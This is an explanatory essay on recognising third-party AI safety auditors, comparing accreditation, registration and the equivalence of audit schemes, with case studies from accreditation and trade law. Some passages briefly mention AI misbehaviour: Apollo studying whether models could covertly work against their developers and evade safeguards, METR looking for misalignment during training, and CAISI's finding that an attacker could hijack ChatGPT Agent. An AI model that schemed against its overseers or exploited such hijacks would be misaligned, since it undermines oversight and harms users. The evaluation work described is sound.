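# Recognising third-party AI safety auditors through equivalence to a common standard

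## What is a third-party AI safety audit, and what does it mean to recognise an auditor?

A third-party AI safety audit is an examination of an AI developer's systems, practices or claims by a body that is neither the developer nor its customer. Outside accountants similarly check companies' books, and testing laboratories check electrical goods. AI safety audits mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers in Illinois and California have begun to write outside auditors into AI law. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

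Nobody has yet settled who qualifies as an auditor. A regulator, or another body with standing, settles this through recognition, which means deciding to rely on an auditor, a set of audit rules or a finished report.

### What separates an audit from a test

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the definition that the rest of this discussion needs. An auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims, which means confirming that a specific statement is true, such as a figure for the computing power that went into training. The auditor also evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks rest on deep, secure access to information that the public does not have. (The paper's 48 authors include staff of several groups that would be natural candidates for the work, so it is partly a profession's description of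 itself.)

The definition includes access because a developer may keep its most dangerous system for internal use, or offer a version with fewer guardrails to selected customers, and a tester with an ordinary account cannot examine either. Brundage and colleagues also want the auditor to look at the whole organisation, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions, because a sound test of one model can still mislead readers about the company.

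Several related activities are less than an audit. In internal testing, the developer's staff check their own product on the developer's release schedule. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, and outsiders often run one. But Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to generalise from such results beyond the test settings. Red-teaming deliberately attacks safeguards to find holes in them, which cannot show that a company meets a standard. Certification is a third party's statement that a product, process, person or management system meets stated requirements. An audit may lead to a certificate, or to a report that the developer has not made its case.

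The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, expressly excludes broader auditing from its account of third-party assessments. It sorts these assessments by purpose: confirming the developer's own work, testing its safety claims by different methods, or supplying it with extra expertise and staff. An outside specialist who designs a test because the developer lacks a biologist serves the last purpose, and is hardly auditing the developer.

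Two reviews by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that assesses risks from frontier models, show how much the scope can vary. In one, from October 2025, METR (2025) examined OpenAI's method for finding out whether someone could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to make it dangerously capable in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing it, so the review does not establish that the model is safe.

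In May 2026 METR (2026) came closer to an audit. It reviewed the argument in the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the framing. This was full verification, but an audit also needs an agreed standard against which to measure Anthropic's practices, and METR had none. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that technical standards for frontier capability evaluations do not yet exist.

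### The parties

In a mature auditing system, the developer gives the auditor access to its systems and answers questions, and the auditor examines the systems and signs a report. A scheme owner writes the audit scheme, which is the set of rules on criteria, methods, auditor qualifications, reporting and oversight for that kind of audit. An accreditor confirms that an auditor is competent and impartial for a stated scope of work. A regulator decides what the law requires and which audits satisfy it. Users, investors, insurers and policymakers rely on the report and suffer the consequences if it is wrong, but most of them cannot check it.

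Frontier AI has developers, auditors and readers of audits, but few organisations that set rules for audits or oversee auditors. Brundage and colleagues observe that when developers grant access to non-public information, they usually do so through bespoke contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. These contracts in effect set the rules that an audit scheme would otherwise set, and the company being audited helps negotiate them. To fill this gap, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

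### Who does the work now, and what they see

METR has the longest public record. The list in METR's *Featured Research* runs from tests of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Companies took part in all of this work except three evaluations of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR accepts no payment for risk assessment, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Donations fund it, and METR's *Updates* reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

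METR's access has deepened over time. In 2025, it received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees for its review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let it test internal models and read their chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. The companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public report, but METR says they had no editorial control. METR (2026) considered periodic risk assessments of a whole company "much more promising" for catching misalignment than an assessment of one model on the day of its release.

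Government institutes do a different job. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. An attacker who combined these flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent could gain control about half the time. The UK AI Security Institute had more internal access. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI gave it internal policy frameworks and model variants with some protections removed, and the institute sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Both accounts come from OpenAI. They describe voluntary help with finding and fixing faults, and neither institute was judging the company.

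Accounting and assurance firms dominate auditing in other fields but do almost no AI safety auditing. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is the closest to such a firm among the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have named.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Embedding lets evaluators watch training, talk to staff and follow up on incidents, whereas evaluators who are not embedded receive a finished model shortly before release.

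Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, with Faculty leading the work. The choice was awkward because Anthropic pays for that work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess.

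METR's arrangement, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question those redactions publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

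UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison holds for the desk and the laptop but not for appointment, because Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own inspectors and a bank does not.

Anthropic's evaluators do not all get these terms, though all of them would be "external evaluators" in a press release. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. Only METR has the highest level of access.

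OpenAI moved later and more narrowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, offering "deep access" to the models and systems in its labs, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. Apollo will put six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, so it looks more like a contractor than an auditor.

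In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short (Transluce's is six weeks). The evaluators have no access to the company's internal messaging, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to attest. Most important for the definition above, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The engagements are serious investigations of particular questions, but they are not yet audits of OpenAI under Brundage and colleagues' definition.

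Interviews are also less useful to an evaluator if employees fear the consequences of giving them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real cause was how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

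### Recognising an auditor, a scheme or a report

A body that recognises an auditor agrees to rely on the work of a named organisation, ideally within a stated scope. The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) took an early step in this direction in February 2025, when it chose a private company, Scale AI, to test models. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the company's announcement, says the two would develop the testing methods together. A body that recognises a scheme agrees to rely on any audit that follows certain rules, whichever qualified auditor performs it. Recognition of a report is narrower still. The body reads one document and accepts it for one purpose, and that acceptance quickly goes out of date because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

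In a hypothetical case, two developers each publish an auditor's finding of "substantial compliance" with their safety policies. One auditor spent a week reading the policies, while the other spent three months testing models and interviewing staff. An insurer deciding whether to cover the two companies can't tell from this wording that the audits were so different.

If a regulator had recognised both auditors as competent firms, both reports would have passed, since a competent firm can still accept a one-week job. If it had recognised a scheme that requires model testing and staff interviews, the one-week report would have failed regardless of the firm's standing. The regulator could also have caught the difference by judging each report itself, but only with its own expert staff and access to the evidence left out of the public versions. A stated assurance level, meaning the degree of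 confidence that an audit's access, methods and duration can support, would also help the insurer, provided someone checked that the auditor was entitled to claim it.

Anyone who relies on an audit faces the insurer's difficulty. An audit is valuable because the auditor sees confidential material, but that confidentiality also prevents readers from repeating the work. They learn slowly from experience, because a thin audit and a thorough one look alike until something goes wrong. The thin one is also cheaper and less trouble for the developer. Brundage and colleagues worry that careless developers can make the same safety claims as careful ones at lower cost. The same worry applies to auditors, because if buyers of audits get the same two words either way, the careful auditor loses the business. This is true even if being paid by the company under audit puts no pressure on the auditor.

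So somebody has to vouch for the auditor. At present the developer does it, by choosing one. There are four main ways to hand the job to someone else, and a government can combine them:

- **Licensing:** the state forbids anyone to perform a given kind of audit without its permission, and can withdraw that permission.
- **Accreditation:** an authoritative body examines an auditor's competence and impartiality and confirms them for a stated scope.
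- **Registration:** the auditor enters a public list by meeting set conditions, which may amount to little more than identifying itself and accepting supervision.
- **Equivalence:** a regulator or other body compares a different audit scheme with a shared reference standard, and accepts the scheme if it gives at least the assurance the standard requires, even though its rules differ.

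## How do certification bodies come to accept one another's certificates?

Certification bodies rely on accreditation to accept one another's certificates. An accreditation body, usually a national one, assesses each certifier. Accreditation bodies around the world also examine one another and agree to treat one another's decisions as reliable. A certifier in Lisbon can rely on a Korean certificate because the Portuguese accreditor trusts the Korean one. Certifiers seldom inspect one another directly, since they compete for clients and a certifier in Lisbon has no practical way to check an audit in Seoul.

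### The chain, step by step

ISO, the worldwide federation of national standards bodies, drafts standards through technical committees, often jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (hence "ISO/IEC"). The national bodies vote on the drafts. A certification body audits a client against a standard and issues a certificate if the client meets it. An accreditation body assesses the certification body and is itself evaluated by other accreditation bodies.

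Online age checks recently went through the early steps towards mutual acceptance. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27566-1, a framework for systems that establish a user's age. The framework covers what suppliers should build but not how a certifier should check it, so the Age Check Certification Scheme wrote scheme rules and requirements for certifiers. The UK's national accreditor, UKAS, reviewed both and cleared them as fit for accreditation, according to Biometric Update's *ACCS publishes conformity assessment requirements for age assurance standard*. Any certifier that gains accreditation can now issue certificates under those rules.

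Frontier AI is not at that point, because the technical standards that the Frontier Model Forum finds missing would be the chain's first link.

### Which standard governs which job

Besides the standards that clients must meet, ISO and IEC publish standards for the organisations that check those clients. Six of these matter here. ISO and IEC did not write any of them for frontier AI, so the last column is a judgement about how well each one fits.

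| Standard | Whose work it governs | What that body produces | Nearest task in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | A decision that a certifier, laboratory or verifier is competent for a stated scope | Overseeing AI auditors |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | A certificate for the way an organisation runs its work | Auditing how a developer applies its safety policy |
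| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | A finding about a product, process or site, often resting on professional judgement | Inspecting the security of a site that stores model weights |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | A test result | Testing a model's capabilities or safeguards |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Validation and verification bodies | A statement on whether somebody's claim holds | Checking a figure or an argument in a risk report |
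| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A certificate for the product | Certifying one version of a model |

ISO/IEC 17029 is the least known of these and probably the most useful for AI. It separates verification from validation. Verification confirms that a claim about the past is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. Validation confirms that a claim about the future is plausible, such as a developer's argument that a safeguard will hold up after release. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report was this kind of work.

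Outside verifiers already check how manufacturers arrive at the carbon footprint figures they publish for their products. In April 2026 Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), the international body for accreditors, recognised this activity within European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of accreditors in Europe and some neighbouring countries. EA (2026) sorts the documents involved into levels. ISO/IEC 17029, at level 3, applies to verifiers of any claim. Level 4 adds requirements for verifiers of greenhouse gas claims, and level 5 contains ISO 14067, which sets out how the manufacturer should calculate the footprint. METR had no document comparable to ISO 14067 for Anthropic's report.

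New fields usually enter the system at levels 4 and 5, while the general standard above them stays the same. In May 2026, EA's general assembly agreed to bring in ISO/IEC 27706, a level 4 standard for bodies that certify how organisations manage privacy (EA, 2026). ISO and IEC have similar standards for AI management systems, with ISO/IEC 42001 for the organisation and ISO/IEC 42006 for its certifier.

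A single scheme may require several of these standards. The EU's cybersecurity certification scheme for chips, smartcards and software requires the certifier to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17065 and the laboratory that tests the product under ISO/IEC 17025. Both standards are long established, but national accreditors still needed to harmonise how they accredited the laboratories, so EA called them to a workshop in April 2026. The kind of frontier AI audit that Brundage and colleagues describe covers the organisation, its models and its claims. An auditor offering the whole service would probably need accreditation under three standards, or partners with the accreditations it lacks.

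### What an accreditor does to a certifier

The current edition of ISO/IEC 17011 (ISO, 2017) ties accreditation to "specific conformity assessment tasks", where conformity assessment means testing, inspecting, certifying and verifying. A certifier applies for a scope, which is a list of activities, and the accreditor assesses it and can declare it competent only for those activities.

Before accepting the application, the accreditor checks whether it has assessors who understand the field. This could delay the accreditation of AI auditors for some time, since few people can judge a test for dangerous biological capabilities and the developers employ many of them.

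The assessors then read the certifier's procedures and visit its office, where they review completed audit files, complaints, and records of why the certifier judged each auditor competent for each kind of client. They also look for conflicts of interest. For example, ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a certifier to sell management-system consultancy, because it would then be auditing its own advice. The accreditor must also be independent of the certifiers it assesses and of their clients. ISO notes that accreditors normally do not distribute profits and generally get their authority from government.

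The assessors accompany a certifier's auditors to a client to see how the certifier works in practice, since its files show only how it intends to work. *The Witnessing of CAB Audits by an Accreditation Body* (2011), guidance from the Accreditation Auditing Practices Group, tells assessors to observe whether the auditors follow the certifier's own procedures and adequately cover the certification criteria, and whether the certifier sent a competent team. IAF's *Witnessing Activities for the Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies* (2019) made rules on witnessing mandatory for accreditors of management-system certifiers.

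Witnessing would be awkward in frontier AI because an accreditor that wanted to watch METR at work inside Anthropic would need Anthropic to show its confidential material to another outsider. If the developer refused, the auditor would lose the chance to demonstrate its competence. A workable AI scheme would have to make the accreditor's access a condition of the audit.

People other than the assessors make the accreditation decision. The accreditor then monitors the certifier over a cycle of at most five years, with normally no more than two years between visits. If it finds serious faults, it can suspend the certifier by temporarily restricting all or part of its scope, permanently cancel part of the scope, or withdraw the accreditation altogether. The certifier may appeal.

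### Who checks the accreditors

Accreditation bodies evaluate one another. According to ILAC, the former international association of laboratory accreditors, a team of peers visits the office of the body under evaluation to determine whether it complies with ISO/IEC 17011. The peers are generally senior staff of experienced accreditation bodies. They also watch the body's assessors carry out real assessments, which may include observing an auditor at work.

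UKAS's *International recognition and the global accreditation network* describes the review UKAS undergoes every four years. A multinational team of more than ten evaluators examines its policies, procedures and services and spends at least a week on site. UKAS passed in November 2024 and expects the next team in November 2028. It publishes the decision letter and the executive summary of the report.

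EA scheduled 21 peer evaluations for 2026. Most renew or extend an existing recognition, but one was an "extraordinary" evaluation of Montenegro's accreditor, meaning it fell outside the normal cycle. The regional associations are evaluated too. Global ACI evaluates EA every four years, most recently in the second half of 2026.

A weakness of peer evaluation is that accreditors judge colleagues who will later judge them. Using a large team from several countries makes it harder for accreditors to agree privately to go easy on each other, but they still share an interest in protecting the system's reputation.

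Mutual recognition also takes years to extend to a new field, as biobanking shows. Biobanks store biological samples for research, and the international standard for them, ISO 20387, dates from 2018. European accreditors had trained evaluators and a working procedure by 2023. EA gave the arrangement final approval in May 2025, when at least nine accreditors were willing to undergo evaluation, and it will start once two have passed. UKAS expects the launch towards the end of 2026. Mutual recognition would then have taken more than three years from the time evaluators were trained, in a field that already had a standard. Frontier AI developers replace their models several times in that period.

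### One worldwide arrangement since January 2026

Until the end of 2025, two organisations ran worldwide recognition, ILAC for testing, calibration, medical testing and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certification, validation and verification. They agreed in 2019 to form a single body, and Global ACI replaced both on 1 January 2026. It is a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand, and its full members include 126 accreditation bodies, according to EA. Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026) said that existing accreditations would stay valid. Certifiers may keep using the old IAF and ILAC marks until about January 2029.

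The merger removes one small obstacle, because an AI audit that combined model tests with a management review would previously have come under two international arrangements.

Under the new Multilateral Recognition Arrangement, accreditation bodies recognise one another's "accreditation programmes and competence as equivalent" (Global ACI, 2026). Each accreditor agrees to accept the others' findings that an organisation is competent within a given scope. For example, if the Korean accreditor finds a laboratory competent to run a certain test, the Portuguese accreditor accepts that finding without repeating the assessment.

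The arrangement does not make two certificates interchangeable. Suppose two AI developers each hold a certificate from an accredited certifier. One covers information security at head office, and the other covers safety management in every team that trains models. Both certifiers are competent, and every signatory must accept that they are, but a reader who took the first certificate as evidence of safe training would be wrong. The arrangement leaves the comparison of audit schemes with different rules to others.

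The arrangement also doesn't bind regulators. DAkkS (2026), Germany's national accreditor, points out that certificates gain mutual recognition only if a state refers to the arrangement in law, or if the parties to a voluntary scheme agree to it by contract. UKAS's summary of mutual recognition, "Accredited once, accepted everywhere", is therefore too generous. For example, under the EU's carbon border levy, importers of steel, cement and some other goods need an independent verifier to check the emissions from producing them. EU law requires every such verifier, including one based elsewhere, to hold accreditation from a national accreditor in the EU or the wider European Economic Area, however good its standing at home.

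Germany has also hesitated to join. DAkkS's *German Accreditation Advisory Board* reports that the board advised against membership because the new organisation had no international legal recognition among World Trade Organization members and joining could cause antitrust problems. DAkkS later sent a letter of intent, conditional on changes to the organisation's statutes, but its delegation still attended the April 2026 meetings as observers. Germany was therefore not a member when the new arrangement's first year began, though DAkkS remains subject to peer evaluation in EA.

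Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) offers a one-sentence model clause for regulators and lawmakers who want to use the system. The clause requires certificates from bodies whose accreditor has signed the arrangement, "for the relevant standard and scope". A lawmaker writing about frontier AI could copy the clause but would need to replace those last words with the name of a standard.

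### PIP: a certified process and a fraudulent product

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants around the world for almost two decades. In 2010 investigators discovered that it had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality management system and the implants' design dossier. It acted as a notified body, an organisation that an EU government designates to assess products before sale. It suspended the certificates in March 2010, after the fraud was discovered.

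The courts have disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's responsibility ever since. On 14 November 2013 the commercial court in Toulon ruled against the firm. Lawyers for the victims and distributors had argued that it never checked the implants themselves, although it could have made unannounced inspections or tested samples. The firm's lawyers replied that its task was only to inspect the manufacturing process (Medical Xpress, 2013). On 2 July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the judgment and dismissed claims from distributors and more than 3,000 other people (Yeo, 2015, *TÜV Rheinland’s legal woes over PIP will strengthen NBs sector*). It found that the firm had "respected the obligations incumbent upon it" (quoted in Reuters, 2015, *Appeal court clears inspectors in French breast implants case*). France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, overturned the 2015 ruling in October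 2018 and ordered a retrial.

In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies have no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records. It added that a body with evidence of a faulty device must do what is necessary to follow it up.

Three French appeal courts then reached conflicting decisions within five months. Versailles ruled in favour of TÜV Rheinland in January 2021. In February, Aix-en-Provence ruled against it in a case brought by more than 13,000 women. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported the court's reasoning that PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made, and that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed. In May, Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent towards some 2,700 women. On 25 May 2023 the Court of Cassation quashed all or part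 of the three courts' judgments and sent the case to Lyon, where further appeals remained possible.

In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland argues that PIP deceived its auditors with extensive paperwork and hid every trace of the other gel, and that the criminal courts treated the certifier as a victim of that fraud. It adds that its role under the rules was to verify procedures, not to test the finished product. TÜV Rheinland is a party to an ongoing lawsuit over the case, but the criminal convictions and the 2017 ruling support much of its account.

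The failure happened at the audit, under a standard that let a certifier approve a product based on its maker's paperwork. The maker, PIP, was lying. An accreditor watching TÜV Rheinland's auditors at PIP would probably have seen them follow their procedures correctly. The check the Aix judges had in mind required only purchase records and a production count, not a laboratory. AI auditors could do something similar by comparing the computing power a developer has bought or rented with the training runs it declares.

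In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years, test samples, and compare purchases of critical raw materials with output. It also brought in experts from other member states to help assess the notified bodies. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years.

### Ali Enterprises: an accredited certifier and an unaccredited auditor

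On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Twenty-two days earlier the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* describes hundreds of workers trapped behind barred windows, with one open exit.

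Social Accountability International owned the standard and had formed Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS), which accredited the certifiers, including RINA. RINA never went to the factory, however. It subcontracted the audit to RI&CA, which SAAS had not accredited and which visited in June and July 2012, according to the timeline of the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group that has campaigned on behalf of the victims.

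On that account, the failure lay between accreditor and certifier, because SAAS had accredited RINA but people SAAS had never accredited did the work. RINA had also certified about 100 companies in Pakistan, The Express Tribune reported, which should have raised questions. The audit itself also failed if conditions on the day of the fire were typical of the factory. A worker who had been there five years told the Clean Clothes Campaign that management put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came.

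RINA denies that the audit failed. It says the factory met the standard at the time, and that photographs and other evidence gathered after the fire point to a substantial change in the two months after the audit. This is possible for the extinguishers and blocked exits, but it is harder to believe that the window bars were fitted in that time. If a factory can go from compliant to lethal in two months, a buyer can learn very little from a certificate about later conditions.

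No court has settled the point. On 22 September 2020 an anti-terrorism court in Karachi treated the fire as arson. It sentenced two former members of a political party to death and four of the factory's gatekeepers to life imprisonment, but did not sentence the owners. Clean Clothes Campaign objects in *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* that the certificate had removed any incentive for the owners or their main customer, the German retailer KiK, to make the building safer. Arson explains how the fire began, but not why so many people could not get out. In September 2018 a coalition of human rights, labour and consumer groups brought a complaint against RINA before the Italian contact point for the OECD's guidelines on business conduct, which mediates and cannot award damages.

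Five days after the fire, RINA suspended its SA8000 audits in Pakistan. It later reviewed the case with SAAS, and RINA says that SAAS then significantly revised the standard, especially on fire safety. Stricter fire rules would help an honest and capable auditor, but they would not stop an accredited certifier from handing its audits to a firm that no accreditor had examined. Preventing that requires a rule that accreditation must cover whoever visits the site.

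## How is one audit scheme judged equivalent to another?

Accreditation covers auditors but not the schemes they apply, so somebody still has to compare the schemes and decide whether different rules give at least as much assurance as the reference standard. Food regulators, organic farming authorities and financial supervisors have long done this, with mixed results.

### Equivalence and its neighbours

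The Soil Association (2024), a British organic certifier, describes equivalent standards as "comparable but not identical" and compliant ones as identical. If a reference standard requires auditors to spend ten days on site, a scheme that requires six days on site and a year of remote access to the records does not comply with it, but may be equivalent.

Harmonisation makes the rules alike, which leaves less to compare. Australia and New Zealand have harmonised much of their food law. Mutual recognition may rest on harmonised rules, on findings of equivalence or largely on trust. In 2017 the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories. Equivalence is a finding that one side can make alone, without the other making one in return.

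### What trade law requires

Equivalence is most developed in trade law, because exporters do not want to run a plant differently for every country they sell to. The WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement) covers food safety and animal and plant health. Under Article 4, members "shall accept" another member's measures as equivalent, even if those measures differ from their own, if the exporting country "objectively demonstrates" that the measures achieve the importing country's appropriate level of protection. That level is the amount of risk the importing country is willing to tolerate.

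The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers most other product rules, requires less. Under Article 2.7, members need only give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign technical regulations as equivalent, provided they are satisfied that the foreign regulations adequately fulfil the objectives of their own. Article 6.1 is closer to auditing because it covers the results of tests, inspections and certification. Members must accept foreign results "whenever possible", even from different procedures, if they are satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance. The article treats accreditation as an indication that the foreign body is competent, but the importing country still has to judge the procedures.

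The *Guidelines on the Judgement of Equivalence of Sanitary Measures* (2003) turn the SPS rule into a procedure. They come from Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards body of the UN's food and health agencies. Suppose an importing country requires cheesemakers to pasteurise their milk, and an exporting country wants to control bacteria in raw-milk cheese by ageing and testing it instead. The exporting country asks why the rule exists, and the importing country explains which hazard it addresses and how it achieves the desired protection. The importing country then specifies an objective basis for comparison, such as the level of a particular bacterium in the finished cheese, and the exporting country submits its evidence. If the importing country has concerns, it must give its reasons and, if possible, suggest a remedy. The exporting country can supply more information or change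 its proposal before the importing country decides.

The burden of proof stays with the exporting country throughout, and it must open its inspection system to examination on request. After a favourable judgement, each side must promptly tell the other about significant changes that could affect the judgement. The importing country must also be able to say what its own rule achieves, because a regulator that has never measured this can compare another scheme with its own only by the wording.

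Lawyers disagree about what a foreign measure must match under Article 4. In a dispute over Australian restrictions on salmon, the WTO's Appellate Body distinguished a country's chosen level of protection from the measures it uses to reach that level. On a literal reading, a foreign measure must reach the chosen level, so a country could declare a very ambitious level, fall short of it at home, and refuse a foreign measure as good as its own. Delev and Greaves Siew (2024), in *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, argue that the foreign measure need only match what the importing country's own measures achieve. They rely on the agreement's purpose, a decision of the WTO committee that oversees it, and the negotiating history. Their reading is fairer, but it gives a poor audit scheme a good claim to acceptance if the regulator already accepts audits that are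 equally poor.

Equivalence has worked less well in trade than negotiators hoped. Delev and Greaves Siew count 36 recognition decisions since 1995 and only 11 notifications of recognition to the WTO committee. Nearly 10% of the trade concerns raised there involve equivalence. Recognition is rare partly because evidence is costly to produce and there is disagreement over what it proves. Delev and Greaves Siew put more weight on the structure of the obligation, which in effect lets the importing country refuse until the exporting country has proved its case. They conclude that recognition depends on regulators already trusting one another, and recommend joint audits and inspections as one way to build that trust.

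Countries also have reason to be cautious because recognising one partner makes it harder to turn away the next. The SPS Agreement forbids arbitrary discrimination between members in similar conditions, so a later applicant with equally good evidence can demand the same treatment.

Whole systems are harder to compare than single measures. The obligation in Article 4 probably covers only individual measures, though countries may choose to recognise entire systems. Codex Alimentarius adopted separate guidelines on the equivalence of national food control systems in 2023. In 2024 its committee on food inspection considered a draft that would consolidate its equivalence guidelines and sent it back for more work, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). An audit scheme is much more like a food control system than a single measure such as a rule about pasteurising milk, because it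 combines criteria, methods, auditor qualifications and oversight.

### The logic of the comparison

Equivalence may hold in only one direction. If scheme B gives more assurance than scheme A, a regulator who accepts A should also accept B, but a regulator who requires B has no reason to accept A.

Equivalence also need not carry over from one pair of schemes to the next. Suppose, unrealistically, that a single score could express the assurance an audit gives, and that regulators ignore shortfalls of up to five points. If scheme A scores 100, B scores 96 and C scores 92, then B is acceptable in place of A, and C in place of B, but C is not acceptable in place of A because it scores eight points lower. If each comparison tolerates a shortfall of *t*, a chain of *k* comparisons can end up to *kt* below where it began. Phrases such as "substantially equivalent", which appears in Illinois's AI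 law, leave room for shortfalls to add up in this way.

Comparing every scheme to one fixed standard keeps the minimum from falling as more schemes are accepted. If the standard is set at 100 and the tolerance is five, every accepted scheme scores at least 95. Accepted schemes may still differ greatly, since one could score 95 and another 140. A reader who sees that both are "equivalent to the standard" knows that both meet the minimum, but not which is better.

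The reference standard also saves work. Comparing eight schemes with one standard takes eight comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 28, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* schemes. Adding a ninth scheme takes one more comparison with the standard, or eight more if it has to be compared with every other scheme. However, when the standard changes, every scheme needs to be compared with it again, and an error in the standard affects them all.

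Audit schemes can't be reduced to one score, because one may give auditors deeper access while another has better-qualified auditors. An assessor who lets deeper access make up for weaker qualifications has to decide how much of one offsets a lack of the other. The alternative is to set a separate minimum for each quality. This is easier to apply consistently, but it can exclude a strong scheme over one missing element, which equivalence was supposed to prevent.

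### Rules, practice and results

Two schemes may be equivalent on paper but not in practice. A body that recognises schemes can compare their text, practice or results. Evidence is easiest to get for text and hardest for results.

| What the judge compares | Evidence | What this evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Both sets of rules, matched clause by clause | Rules that nobody follows |
| Practice | Audit files, auditors' qualifications, time spent, observed audits | Auditors who follow every rule and overlook the fault |
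| Results | Repeat inspections of the same sites, trials with known faults, later failures | Disasters too rare to count |

Codex Alimentarius notes that countries can usually compare food legislation only in words, but can often compare specific requirements in numbers, such as how far each measure reduces a hazard. Inspection programmes fall between the two.

On TÜV Rheinland's account of the PIP case, only a comparison of results would have shown that anything was wrong.

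The most direct measure of an audit scheme's results is the share of real faults that its auditors find. A second team could estimate this by re-inspecting a sample of sites. If it found 20 serious faults and the original auditors had reported 15 of them, the original auditors' detection rate would be 75%, though the true rate would be lower if both teams missed the same faults. An investigator would need roughly 330 faults under each scheme to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a scheme that finds 75% of faults from one that finds 65%, at the usual 5% significance level. Food certification produces enough audits for this, but a field with a handful of audited companies would have to rely on trials with planted faults.

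### Food safety: many private schemes, one benchmark

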